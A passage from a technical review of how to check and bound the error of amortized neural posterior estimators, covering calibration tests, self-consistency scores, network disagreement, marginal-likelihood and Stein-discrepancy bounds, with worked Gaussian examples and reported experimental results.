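Suppose an engineer mistakenly trains the Gaussian network on parameters from N(2/3, 1/3) instead of the intended prior, N(0, 1), and the network learns exact inference for the wrong prior. At x = 2, it returns N(1, 0.25), the same answer as before. After a new observation y, it returns N((4 + y)/5, 1/5), which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives when N(1, 0.25) is the prior. The ranks are therefore uniform, and no number of repetitions or choice of test quantity will reveal the error, even though the harm probability is still 12.6 times too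 low. Ordinary SBC with the intended prior would easily detect this mistake, because the network's 95% regions would contain only 70% of the true values. Säilynoja and colleagues call passing their check "necessary but not sufficient" for trusting the posterior.

*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) describes how a check that draws its parameters from the fitted posterior mainly tests the region where that posterior is already concentrated. If a network wrongly rules out harmful values of θ, few of the simulated datasets will come from those values. Drawing from a broader distribution restores them, but errors of opposite sign can then partly cancel, as they do in ordinary SBC.

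### Not rejecting is different from bounding

A significance test limits the probability of rejecting a correct posterior. Bounding the error also requires a guarantee about incorrect posteriors, for example that the test rejects with probability at least 95% whenever the error at x_o is larger than δ. A pass would then rule out errors larger than δ with 95% confidence. None of the methods above provides this guarantee for a single observation.

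The theorem behind L-C2ST assumes the best possible classifier, which Linhart and colleagues say is never available in practice. The local coverage test also depends on a regression that is accurate at x_o. The tester can measure either model's average error on held-out cases, but not its error at x_o. Without an assumption about how quickly the network's error can change with x, cases at other values of x do not constrain the error at x_o. The same difficulty reappears as a formal impossibility result for credible regions.

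The difficulty is worst at rare observations. In the Gaussian example, only about two of 10,000 simulated cases have x above 5, so any regression or classifier has to extrapolate there. At x = 5, the exact probability of harm is 50%. The tester can run more simulations in that region, but this may be impractical when x contains thousands of values.

Harmful cases are even rarer. Of the 19 cases with x between 2 and 2.2, fewer than one on average would have a true value above 2.5, so a local test provides little evidence about the tail that a guardrail uses.

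### Using the tests to direct computation

These tests can be useful even if they certify nothing. If a test locates likely failures, the operator can run a slow, accurate method on those queries and accept the fast answer elsewhere. The case studies support this use. Posterior SBC showed which version of the grouped-data model to use for each dataset, and L-C2ST showed that the brain-signal network was weakest near the edges of the prior, where further training simulations would probably help most. Deistler and colleagues recommend responding to a failed check with more simulations, a different network or method, or a revised model. They also caution that local checks usually take much more computation than global ones.

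How much such screening helps depends on the test's power. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 queries have seriously wrong answers and that the test flags 5% of the correct answers. If it detects 90% of the errors, the operator recomputes about 93 answers, and the share of wrong answers among the rest falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If it detects only 39%, the power of the 19-case test above, the share falls to about 3.3%. Screening improves the system as a whole in both cases, but the operator can calculate the remaining error rate only with an estimate of the test's power on the errors that occur in deployment. That rate is also an average over the queries that pass.

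## What can be checked without any reference posterior?

The tests described so far use simulated cases, where the tester knows the true parameter. Two checks also work on real observations, where the true parameter is unknown. An operator who can evaluate the prior and the likelihood can check whether an answer satisfies an identity that follows from Bayes' rule, as an exact answer must. An operator who can train several networks can check whether their answers to the same query agree. Failing either check proves that some answer is wrong, but passing does not bound the error.

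### A ratio that should not vary

Prior times likelihood, divided by the exact posterior, equals the marginal likelihood p(x). Since p(x) does not depend on θ, the quotient is the same at every θ. Putting the network's density in place of the exact posterior gives the self-consistency ratio:

r(θ) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / q(θ | x)

If r varies with θ, the network's posterior is wrong, and we can detect this without knowing p(x). In the Gaussian example, r is 0.073 at θ = 1 and 0.696 at θ = 2.5, while the exact posterior would give 0.104 at both. r is too high at θ = 2.5 because the network's density there is too low.

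Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) prove the converse in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*. If r equals the same constant A at every θ, then q(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / A. Integrating both sides over θ gives 1 = p(x)/A, so A = p(x) and q is the exact posterior.

Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, turned this criterion into a score, the variance of log r over samples from the network's own answer:

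V(x) = Var_q[log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x)]

In the Gaussian example, log r(θ) = −2.612 + (θ − 1)². Under the network's answer, θ − 1 is normal with variance 0.25, so (θ − 1)² has variance 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, which is the score.

The average of log r over the same samples is the ELBO, which could not be used to distinguish this network from an exact one at x = 2.094 in the first section. The score can be used to tell them apart because it would be zero for the exact network.

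For small errors, V/2 also approximates the KL divergence. If ℓ = log(q/p), where p is the exact posterior, then log r = log p(x) − ℓ. The unknown log p(x) is constant for a given x, so V is the variance of ℓ. If q covers all of p, the average of e^(−ℓ) under q is 1. Expanding the logarithm of that average to second order gives 0 ≈ −KL(q to p) + V/2, or KL(q to p) ≈ V/2. In the Gaussian example, V/2 is 0.0625 and the KL is 0.097, so the approximation is already about a third too low.

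Unlike the tests in the previous section, this one has no false-alarm rate. If q is exact, every sample gives the same value of log r, apart from rounding. But every trained network is slightly inexact, so the operator has to decide how large a score matters, and the score is a poor guide to errors in the probability of harm:

| Answer at x = 2 | Score V | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| N(1, 0.5), the exact posterior | 0 | 0.017 |
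| N(1, 0.25), the network in the example | 0.125 | 0.00135 |
| N(0.5, 0.889), shifted and too wide | 1.19 | 0.017 |
| N(0, 1), the prior | 4.5 | 0.0062 |
| Exact posterior with everything above 2.5 removed | 0 | 0 |

The shifted answer has nearly ten times the score of N(1, 0.25), yet its probability of harm is correct. The answer in the last row assigns harm zero probability and gets a perfect score.

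### A missed peak

The truncated answer gets a score of zero because it is proportional to the exact posterior wherever it has any mass. On its own samples, r is constant at 0.983 times p(x). Only a value of θ above 2.5 would reveal the error, and none of its samples can be that large.

The same thing happens when a posterior has several peaks and the network finds only some of them. In the first section's example of a thrown ball, a distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one. Suppose both are equally probable and the network describes the low throw perfectly but misses the high one. Then r is half of p(x) at every sample and the score is zero, although half the posterior is missing. Most networks give every θ at least a little density, but the missing peak would still be hard to detect. If the network gave the high throw a probability of one in a million, the score would be 0.00019,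 and 1,000 samples would have a 99.9% chance of containing no high throw.

The proof that a zero score implies an exact answer therefore holds only if the sampled values of θ cover the whole posterior. Schmitt et al. and Mishra et al. both sample from the network's answer, because that usually makes the variance easier to estimate. Sampling from the prior instead would reveal the truncation, since 0.6% of prior draws exceed 2.5. But Schmitt et al. warn that the estimate can be unreliable when the sampling distribution is much wider than the posterior. With many parameters, few prior draws would land near a small missed peak.

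Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measured how misleading a constant ratio can be for neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw from a distribution whose density is known up to a constant. Practitioners usually check these samplers by their effective sample size, which is 1 when the ratio is constant and lower when it varies. On a target with eight peaks in 16 dimensions, a sampler that reproduced one peak exactly had an effective sample size of about 0.99 but missed 87% of the probability. Trained networks that found two of the eight peaks scored between 0.91 and 0.97 but missed 78–87%. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) had already pointed out that checks using only the model's own samples have this weakness, and *Beyond ELBOs* (2024) extends the point to the ELBO.

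Xu's alternative is to look for peaks directly, by running an optimizer uphill on the density from many random starting points. A local Gaussian approximation then estimates the probability around each peak, and the result shows which peaks the sampler underweights. On artificial targets with known answers, the method estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation spent training the sampler. It also gives a warning that the search is incomplete if adding starting points keeps turning up more peaks. Of 60 test runs, 16 produced no warning, and 15 of those had errors below 0.01. The warning can fail when a peak is hard to reach. With 32 starting points on one target, the search found four of eight peaks, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

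Xu also proves that no such search can certify that nothing is missing. For any algorithm that evaluates the density and its first two derivatives at finitely many points, with finite precision, an adversary can add a narrow peak far from all of those points. The algorithm still gets the same values, but nearly all the probability now lies in the new peak. Ruling out such a peak requires an assumption about the density between the evaluated points. An amortized system would also need a new search for every query, which would make it slower.

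### Using the score in training

The score needs no true parameters, so developers can also minimize it during training, including on real observations. Schmitt and colleagues added it to the usual loss on simulated pairs. In one experiment, they trained a network on 1,024 simulations to locate a hidden source in two dimensions from 30 noisy measurements. They compared the network's posterior with an MCMC reference using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The added loss reduced this distance from 0.39 to between 0.27 and 0.32, depending on how many samples they used to estimate the variance.

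Mishra and colleagues computed the new part of the loss on unlabeled observations, which can be real data. In a test with ten parameters, they trained networks on 1,024 simulations centred on 0 and computed the score on 32 unlabeled observations centred on 3. An ordinary network returned posteriors with almost no width for observations centred on 2 or beyond. The network trained with the added loss stayed close to the exact posterior, even well beyond 3.

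The same researchers tested the method on air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States, using long MCMC runs as the reference. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the reference (lower is better) for two of the five parameters. β measures how strongly one year's change in traffic predicts the next year's, and σ is the size of the noise.

| Countries used to compute the score | β | log σ |
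|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 0.054 | 0.170 |
| All 15 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The answers were almost exact when the training included every country's data. With only four countries, the estimate of the noise barely improved. Much of the benefit therefore came from fitting the network to the queries it would later answer, and a new query would not automatically benefit in the same way.

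The missed-peak problem also affects training. On simulated pairs, the ordinary loss heavily penalizes a network when a true parameter falls in a peak the network has missed. Observations outside the simulated range come without true parameters, so only the self-consistency loss applies to them. When that loss is computed with samples from the network's own posterior estimate, it hardly penalizes a missed peak. The normal example could not show this because its posteriors have a single peak.

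Further training can also undo earlier gains. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, first trained networks on simulations and then minimized the score on one real dataset after another. In a regression problem with ten successive tasks, the final network was worse on earlier tasks than one trained only on simulations. Replaying one small batch of data from each earlier task during training largely solved the problem. Penalizing changes to the weights most important for earlier tasks was only marginally better than simulation-only training. Another case study, on human reaction times, showed no clear forgetting, perhaps because the datasets were similar. A check passed before such an update is not evidence that the updated network would pass, but an operator can recompute the score on old queries without knowing their true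 parameters.

### When the likelihood is learned too

If a simulator has no usable likelihood, developers can train a second network to approximate the likelihood and use its output in r. The proof above then fails, because errors in the two networks can cancel.

Mishra and colleagues give an extreme case in which the posterior network always returns the prior and the likelihood network ignores θ. In the Gaussian example, the likelihood network could return N(0, 2), the overall distribution of x, for every θ. The prior then cancels in the ratio, leaving the correct p(x) at every θ, so the score is zero. With the true likelihood, the score would be 4.5 at x = 2. The network that returns the prior therefore passes this check, as it did the average calibration tests.

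In practice, both networks also train on simulated pairs, which discourages this solution. Schmitt and colleagues still found substantial gains with learned likelihoods. On the Two Moons problem from the previous section, a network trained with the added loss on 512 simulations matched an ordinary one trained on 4,096. For a model that generates series of 160 values, the added loss reduced the distance to the reference from 0.88 to 0.54.

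On Two Moons with 4,096 simulations, the loss added by Schmitt and colleagues narrowed the typical 95% range of log r for a single dataset from 10.2 to 1.1. They treat this width as a measure of approximation error, but the added loss minimizes nearly the same quantity, and when the likelihood is learned, the range can be narrow even if the approximation is wrong.

The gains were less reliable outside the training range. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) estimated p(x) in a 20-dimensional normal model, where its exact value is known. With the true likelihood, the added loss gave nearly perfect estimates for data centred on 5, where the researchers had also computed the score, and only small errors for data centred on 8. With a learned likelihood, the added loss did not consistently help, though training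 the likelihood network on a wider range of parameters sometimes improved the results. They also used the score to update only the posterior network, so that the likelihood network could not adapt to the posterior network's errors.

### Comparing independently trained networks

A second check needs neither a likelihood nor the density of a posterior over θ. Researchers have studied it most closely for prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), the table-reading networks from the first section. Developers train a PFN on many synthetic tables, each generated by a task drawn at random from a prior over tasks. The network takes the labelled rows of a table D and a new row x, and returns probabilities for the new row's label y. If the label records whether harm occurred, the network gives a probability of harm directly.

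The exact answer is the posterior predictive distribution, the average of every possible task's prediction, weighted by the task's posterior probability given D:

π(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x) dΠ(p | D)

Here Π(p | D) is the posterior over tasks p. Training minimizes the average of −log q(y | x, D), which is equivalent to minimizing the average KL divergence from π to q. This average divergence is the amortization error. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) attributes it to the limited range of functions a network can represent. Hülskamp and colleagues call this part approximation error and add two others. Estimation error comes from training on a finite number of tables, and optimization error comes from training that does not find the best available weights.

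They also split the error in a second way. Suppose K networks give predictions q_1, …, q_K for the same query, and let q̄ be their average. For each network, KL(π to q_k) is the average of log π − log q_k over outcomes drawn from π. Averaging over the networks and subtracting KL(π to q̄) cancels log π, which leaves:

(1/K) Σ KL(π to q_k) = KL(π to q̄) + E_π[log q̄ − (1/K) Σ log q_k]

The last term is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero only if the networks agree on every outcome that has positive probability under π. Averaging the equation over the prior splits the networks' mean amortization error into a shared part, which remains after averaging their predictions, and a removable part, which averaging the predictions eliminates.

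Only the removable part can be measured without a reference. Its formula contains no log π, and outcomes simulated from the prior can replace draws from π. A developer can therefore estimate it by comparing the networks' average loss on synthetic tables with the loss of their averaged prediction. The shared part still contains log π, which nobody can compute.

Suppose the exact probability of harm is 0.017. If one network returns 0.00135 and another returns 0.0326, their mean error is 0.016 nats, and averaging their answers removes all of it. If both return 0.00135, their mean error is 0.027 nats, and averaging removes none of it because both networks share the same error. The average is then 12.6 times too low, even though their answers are identical.

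Disagreement between networks gives a lower bound on error but no upper bound. If two networks return 0.00135 and 0.0326 for the same quantity, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.0156 or more, half the difference between the two values. Hülskamp and colleagues describe disagreement as a possible label-free certificate of uncertainty from pretraining.

### Disagreement that more training does not remove

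If the remaining error came only from too little training data, independently trained networks would converge as the data grew. Hülskamp and colleagues tested this with two PFN designs, TabICLv2 and the smaller nanoTabPFN. They trained four networks of each kind on separate synthetic data and varied the number M of pretraining tables while keeping the number of training steps fixed.

The estimation error fell roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of training tables, with fitted exponents between 0.86 and 1.14. It was estimated by comparing the networks' loss with that of a reference network trained on at least a million tables, a comparison that cancels the error they all share.

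By contrast, the rate of disagreement between two networks fell quickly at first but flattened beyond about 10,000 tables. The researchers measured this rate as how often the networks chose different most probable labels for the same row in real datasets. Between that point and the largest training sets, TabICLv2's rate fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%, and nanoTabPFN's from 6.7% to 3.7%. This measure counts only differences in the top label, so two networks that put the probability of harm at 0.1% and 2% would count as agreeing.

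Using larger networks reduced disagreement only a little. When TabICLv2 was enlarged from 1.5 to 9 million weights, disagreement fell from 7.5% to 5.9% on real data and from 9.4% to 8.2% on synthetic tables, where the split into shared and removable error applies exactly. The larger networks were also more accurate individually, and the researchers infer that size mainly reduces the shared error.

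The pattern also held for eight full-size networks, each with 27.5 million weights, which the researchers trained in three stages. Every stage improved the individual networks, but on 170 real classification datasets the log score of their averaged prediction stayed about 0.8% better than that of the average network. Averaging four networks gave about 85% of the gain from averaging eight. For smaller models, the researchers also tried varying the weights around a single trained solution to capture the uncertainty. This generally helped less than averaging separate networks, so most of the removable error seems to come from differences between whole training runs.

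On real data, networks can also disagree when a table is unlike anything in the prior. The full-size networks' median divergence was 0.0011 nats on datasets within the prior's range and 0.0043 nats on datasets that mostly lay outside it or had test rows from other periods or groups. High disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but its size here does not measure the removable amortization error alone.

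### Where the error is concentrated

The Markov chain comparison from the first section shows what agreement and calibration can miss. Hülskamp and colleagues generated labels with small neural networks of two sizes and used 512 test tasks for each size. They gave the PFN between 4 and 4,096 labelled rows and ran 24 chains per task, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps.

A small share of the inputs accounted for most of the error. With 64 labelled rows, the worst 10% of inputs contributed 60–66% of the total KL divergence, and with 1,024 or more rows they contributed over 80%. The worst 10% of tasks contributed at most a third. The worst inputs were mostly near the boundary where the two labels are about equally probable. Most of the gain from averaging separate networks also came from a few inputs, and little of it came from confident predictions.

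The PFN was well calibrated on average. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a predictor that is neither over- nor underconfident overall, was within 0.03 of 1 for tables with at least 64 labelled rows. Yet with 4,096 rows, its prediction fell outside the range of the 24 chains' predictions for more than a third of inputs, and its divergence from the pooled chains was 5.5 times that of a single chain. When large tables had been rarer in pretraining, its prediction fell outside the range for over two thirds of inputs, and its divergence was 11 times that of a single chain.

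The reference's chains disagreed most near the same boundary, so the researchers could not separate the PFN's error from the reference's error at individual inputs there. In a version of the experiment with numerical outcomes, the PFN predicted better than the reference on the largest tables because pooling the chains had made the reference too wide.

These measurements provide little evidence about errors around a harm threshold of 1%. Errors near the boundary, where the probability of harm is about 50%, can dominate an average KL divergence, while a probability of 0.1% that should be 2% contributes little. With many rows, the PFN tended to be underconfident in its most confident predictions. For a rare harm, that would usually mean overestimating the probability, which is the safer error, but the PFN could still underestimate it for a particular query.

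### Why agreement proves nothing about shared error

Independently trained networks share their prior, architecture, loss and training recipe, and any of these can push them all towards the same wrong answer. The previous section described an engineer who trains the Gaussian network on parameters from N(2/3, 1/3) instead of N(0, 1). Ten networks trained on those parameters would all return N(1, 0.25) at x = 2 if each learned its task perfectly, and adding more networks would make the agreement look more convincing without revealing the error.

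The self-consistency ratio would catch this mistake if the operator computed it with the intended prior, because the score would be 0.125. Disagreement between networks can catch some missed peaks that leave the ratio constant. In the thrown-ball example, if each of five networks finds one of the two peaks at random, the chance that all five find the same one is only one in 16. But if the low throw is easier to learn and each network finds only that peak with probability 95%, all five will do so 77% of the time. Their answers would then agree and each would score zero, even though half the posterior was missing.

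## Can a numerical bound on the error be computed after the fact?

A numerical bound can be computed after the fact if the operator can evaluate the prior and the likelihood and accepts some assumptions about the exact posterior. Most of the available bounds come from work on variational inference, which fits an approximate posterior to one observation at a time, but they also hold for an amortized network's answer. They limit its error in nats, in the mean or in the variance, but are usually too loose to support a guardrail on the probability of a rare harm.

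### Bracketing the marginal likelihood

Capping the KL divergence requires an upper bound on log p(x), which the ELBO cannot supply. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues use such an upper bound in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*. Their upper and lower bounds both come from the self-consistency ratio r(θ) of the previous section, averaged over values of θ drawn from the network's answer:

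ELBO = E_q[log r(θ)]

CUBO = ½ log E_q[r(θ)²]

The CUBO, or χ upper bound, comes from *Variational Inference via χ-Upper Bound Minimization* (2016). In its order-2 form, it is half the log of the average of r², where r = p(x, z)/q(z | x) and z is drawn from q. The average of r is p(x), and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the CUBO is never below log p(x).

Twice the difference between the CUBO and log p(x) is the order-2 Rényi divergence, D₂(p to q). This is the logarithm of the average of p/q over the exact posterior p, and it is never smaller than KL(p to q). Replacing the unknown log p(x) with the ELBO gives:

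KL(p to q) ≤ D₂(p to q) ≤ 2(CUBO − ELBO)

This bound is a certificate because the operator can estimate its right-hand side without the exact posterior. The only assumption is that q has nonzero density wherever the exact posterior does. The ELBO may come from any distribution, so the operator can tighten the bound by fitting a second approximation with a higher ELBO.

However, the bound can be infinite, as it is in the Gaussian example. r(θ)² grows in proportion to exp(2(θ − 1)²), exactly as fast as the density of N(1, 0.25) falls, so their product is constant and its integral over the whole line is infinite. The bound is also infinite for any other normal approximation with half the correct variance or less. Huggins and colleagues therefore recommend approximations with heavier tails, such as t-distributions with 40 degrees of freedom.

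### From nats to means and variances

A divergence in nats does not depend on the units of θ. Measuring θ in millimetres instead of metres leaves D₂ unchanged but makes the error in the mean a thousand times larger. Huggins and colleagues construct pairs of distributions with D₂ below 0.4 whose means and variances differ by arbitrarily large amounts relative to the variance of the exact posterior.

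They bring the scale back in through the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W₁ averages the distance itself, and W₂ is the square root of the average squared distance. If m₂ is the square root of the average squared distance of q from its centre, and m₄ is the fourth root of the average fourth power, then:

W₁ ≤ 2 m₂ (exp(D₂) − 1)^(1/2)

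W₂ ≤ 2 m₄ (exp(D₂) − 1)^(1/4)

The W₁ inequality requires q to have a finite second moment, and the W₂ inequality requires a finite fourth moment. A second pair of inequalities uses KL(p to q) instead of D₂, but requires q to have exponential tails for W₁ and Gaussian tails for W₂.

The last step bounds the errors in the summaries that people report. The two means differ by at most W₁, and the mean absolute deviations by at most 2W₁. The standard deviation of each parameter differs by at most W₂. The covariance matrices differ by less than 2W₂(S + W₂), where S is the smaller of the two distributions' largest standard deviations in any direction.

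Each step makes the bound looser. Suppose the network in the Gaussian example is too wide and returns N(1, 1), so that D₂ is finite. The exact value of D₂ is 0.14, but an operator who uses N(1, 1) for both the CUBO and the ELBO gets a bound of 0.45. The inequalities then give error bounds of 1.5 for the mean, which is correct, and 2.3 for the standard deviation, which is off by 0.29.

### How loose the bounds were in experiments

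Huggins and colleagues tested the method on two models, using accurate reference posteriors to measure the true errors. One model has ten parameters and estimates how much a treatment helped pupils in each of eight schools. The other is a regression with two coefficients. The table gives the square roots of the covariance errors, which puts them on the same scale as W₂.

| Approximation | Bound on D₂ | Bound on W₂ | Error in standard deviations | Covariance error |
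|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, original form | 14 | 983 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| Schools, rewritten form | 1.6 | 15 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Regression, independent coefficients, fitted by ELBO | 8.7 | 4.4 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Regression, independent coefficients, fitted by CUBO | 4.9 | 8.4 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Regression, correlated coefficients, fitted by ELBO | 0.006 | 0.39 | below 0.01 | below 0.1 |

The bounds correctly showed that the original form of the schools model was a bad candidate for this kind of approximation. But even for the rewritten form, the bound on W₂ was 15, larger than the posterior's scale of 9.7, although the mean was off by only 0.14. In the regression, the fit with the larger errors had the smaller bound on W₂. That fit was too narrow, which makes the factor m₄ small, so overconfidence can lower the bound. Only the last fit had a bound on D₂ tight enough to be useful by itself.

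Two of the same researchers later reported worse results in higher dimensions. Wang, Kasprzak and Huggins (2023), in *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations*, approximated correlated normal distributions by independent ones and found the Wasserstein bounds too large by a factor of 10 to 1,000. On a funnel-shaped distribution, the bounds were unavailable in most cases with more than ten parameters, because the ratio r varied too much for a reliable estimate of the CUBO.

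### A sampled upper bound can be too low

The operator has to estimate the average of r² from samples. An ELBO estimate is unbiased, so it remains a lower bound on average. The CUBO takes the logarithm of an average, so its estimate is biased downward. *Variational Inference via χ-Upper Bound Minimization* points out that the estimate may therefore fail to be an upper bound.

In the Gaussian example, the correct value of 2(CUBO − ELBO) is infinite, but any finite sample gives a finite estimate, typically about 0.6 with 1,000 samples and 0.9 with a million. Huggins and colleagues first check k̂, an estimate of how heavy the tail of r is, and distrust the bound if k̂ exceeds 0.7. The true tail value here is 0.5, so the network would probably pass this check. The heavy-tailed approximations they recommend avoid this failure, but an operator whose network is already trained has to use the tails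 it has.

A missed peak is more dangerous. If the network in the thrown-ball example gives the high throw a probability of one in a million instead of one half, the correct D₂ is 12.4. But 1,000 samples will almost certainly include no high throw, so r will not vary among them. The estimated CUBO and ELBO will then both be 0.69 nats below log p(x), so the estimated upper bound on the divergence will be zero.

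*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) explains why the marginal likelihood is harder to bound from above than from below. A lower bound requires finding only some regions of high posterior probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there is no additional probability elsewhere.

Replacing the logarithm with a straight line, using the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, removes the bias. The estimate is then again an upper bound on average, but a looser one, as *TUBE* (2026) describes in work on language models. An average over runs is of limited help to someone with one run, though. In the thrown-ball example, rare runs with enormous values would balance the many runs that miss the peak. Huggins and colleagues also suggest concentration inequalities, which can convert an estimate into a bound that holds with high probability. But these need a limit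 on the size or spread of r², including in regions where no sample has fallen.

### Comparing slopes

Stein discrepancies do not require the marginal likelihood p(x). They use the score s(θ), which is the gradient of the log posterior with respect to θ. This equals the gradient of the log prior plus the gradient of the log likelihood, because log p(x) does not depend on θ. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) sets out the theory.

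For a smooth test function g that does not grow too fast, integration by parts shows that g′(θ) + g(θ)s(θ) averages to zero under the exact posterior. An operator can compute this average under the network's answer, and a nonzero value means the answer is wrong. In the Gaussian example, s(θ) = −2(θ − 1), so choosing g(θ) = θ − 1 gives 1 − 2(θ − 1)². This averages to 0 under the exact posterior and to 0.5 under the network's answer, N(1, 0.25). The positive value shows that the network's answer is too narrow.

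A Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a whole set of test functions. The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) chooses a set for which the largest average has a closed form. A kernel k(θ, θ′) measures the similarity of two points, and for one parameter the squared KSD is the average over all pairs of samples of:

s(θ)s(θ′)k + s(θ) ∂k/∂θ′ + s(θ′) ∂k/∂θ + ∂²k/∂θ∂θ′

The computation grows with the square of the number of samples and in proportion to the number of parameters.

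A useful discrepancy should approach zero only if the approximation approaches the exact posterior. This property, called convergence control, depends on the kernel and on the posterior's tails. As *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2025) summarizes, convergence control holds for the inverse multiquadric kernel, (c + |θ − θ′|²)^(−β) with c > 0 and β between 0 and 1. The posterior must also be "distantly dissipative", which roughly means that its density falls fast enough far from the centre for the score to point back toward it.

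Under these conditions, a vanishing KSD guarantees weak convergence, meaning that the averages of bounded continuous functions converge, but means and variances may not. *A Computable Measure of Suboptimality for Entropy-Regularised Variational Objectives* (Chazal, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a vanishing discrepancy also guarantees Wasserstein convergence, so that means and higher moments converge too. The paper's discrepancy equals the KSD for ordinary Bayesian posteriors and also covers newer methods whose target density cannot be evaluated, even up to a constant.

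Convergence control concerns a sequence of approximations, but an operator has only one approximation. A kernel Stein discrepancy of 0.05 does not bound the harm probability unless the operator knows more about the posterior. Huggins and colleagues note that converting a Stein discrepancy into a Wasserstein bound requires constants that usually take extra analysis to find. Wang and colleagues add that the tail condition is not always easy to verify.

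### Wrong weights between distant peaks

Within a peak, the slope of the log density (the score) barely depends on how much probability the peak contains. If a network describes two distant peaks correctly but gives them the wrong weights, its score is wrong only in the valley between them, where it has almost no samples.

The KSD can be small even when the network gives well-separated peaks the wrong probabilities. Suppose the exact posterior has two normal peaks eight units apart, each with standard deviation 1 and probability 0.5. The right-hand peak represents harm, and the network gives it a probability of only 0.1. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) attributes the problem to the Fisher divergence, which limits how large the KSD can be. This divergence is the squared difference between the scores of q and the exact posterior,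 averaged over q. It is about 0.0007 here and 1 in the Gaussian example, although the error in the harm probability is 0.4 here and only 0.016 there. As the peaks move apart, the power of a test based on the KSD falls to its false-alarm rate.

This weakness is consistent with convergence control, because the exact KSD, which the operator cannot compute, is still above zero. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) finds that detecting the wrong weights takes a very large sample when the peaks are far apart.

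The problem also affects methods that minimize the KSD. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) studied a method that minimizes it to pick a representative subset of samples. When the method chose 300 points from 3,000, the subset had the wrong proportions in the two peaks. Researchers have proposed regularized and weighted versions to correct this. A software guide, *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026), uses a two-peaked target throughout because the failure would not show up with a single peak.

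### When the posterior is nearly normal

More can be proved if the posterior has one peak and a known shape. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2022) derives bounds for the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution at the posterior's peak and matches its curvature there. The bounds cover the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event), W₁, and the difference in covariances.

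For n observations and d parameters, the bound on total variation has the form:

TV ≤ A₁/√n + 2D + A₂ n^(d/2) exp(−nκ)

The first term comes from the region near the peak. A₁ grows with the third derivative of the log posterior, which is zero when the posterior is normal. D covers the tail of the normal approximation beyond that region, and the last term covers the posterior's tail.

The bound requires the likelihood and the posterior each to have a single highest point. In a region around these points, the third derivatives must have known limits and the prior density must not be too small. The posterior's curvature at its peak must also exceed its third-derivative limit times the region's radius. Outside the region, the log likelihood must lie at least nκ below its maximum. This last assumption rules out a distant narrow peak, which Xu proved no finite number of density evaluations can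 rule out on their own. The data need not come from the assumed model, because the bound concerns only the distance to that model's posterior.

For a fixed model, the bound usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. It typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d, whereas earlier bounds grew as d^(3/2). If the constant of proportionality were 1, a model with ten parameters would need a million observations for a bound of 0.01. Kasprzak and colleagues show that a user can compensate for the remaining error in a credible region by choosing a larger one. If the bound is 0.02, for example, a region with 97% probability under the approximation has at least 95% under the exact posterior.

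Computing the constants can be difficult. Kasprzak and colleagues describe a grid search for the largest third derivative as robust, but it requires a lot of computation when there are many parameters. Simpler optimizers are faster but sometimes return a wrong value, which could make the reported bound invalid without warning.

An operator could use such a bound to certify a network, because the total variation distance between the network's posterior and the exact posterior is at most the distance from the network's posterior to the Laplace approximation, plus the bound. But an operator with a certified Laplace approximation for a query has little need for the network's answer.

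One step in the proof is useful for other approximations too. If the log posterior curves downward everywhere with curvature at least λ, then the log-Sobolev inequality gives:

KL(q to p) ≤ Fisher divergence / (2λ)

In the Gaussian example, the prior and the likelihood each contribute a curvature of 1, so λ = 2. The Fisher divergence is 1, so KL(q to p) is at most 0.25. Its actual value is 0.097. A related inequality bounds W₂ by the square root of 2KL/λ, which is at most 0.5 here, so neither the mean nor the standard deviation can be off by more than 0.5. The operator can compute these bounds without the marginal likelihood or the exact posterior. But a posterior with two separate peaks curves upward between them, so no positive λ exists and the inequality does not apply. The Stein discrepancy also fails in this case.

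### Lower bounds on a chosen error

An operator who cares about one quantity can test that quantity directly. The diagnostic by Wang and colleagues starts many short Markov chains at samples from the approximation and lets them drift towards the exact posterior:

1. Draw N starting points from the approximation.
2. Run each chain for T steps, tuning the step size jointly across chains.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the change in the chosen quantity, such as a mean, a variance or a quantile.
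4. If the interval excludes zero, its end nearest zero is a lower bound on the size of the original error.

This works if the error in the quantity never grows from one step to the next and never changes sign. Wang and colleagues generally expect both conditions to hold but have no check for them. They do check whether the chains have moved enough, by requiring the correlation between their starting and final positions to be close to zero.

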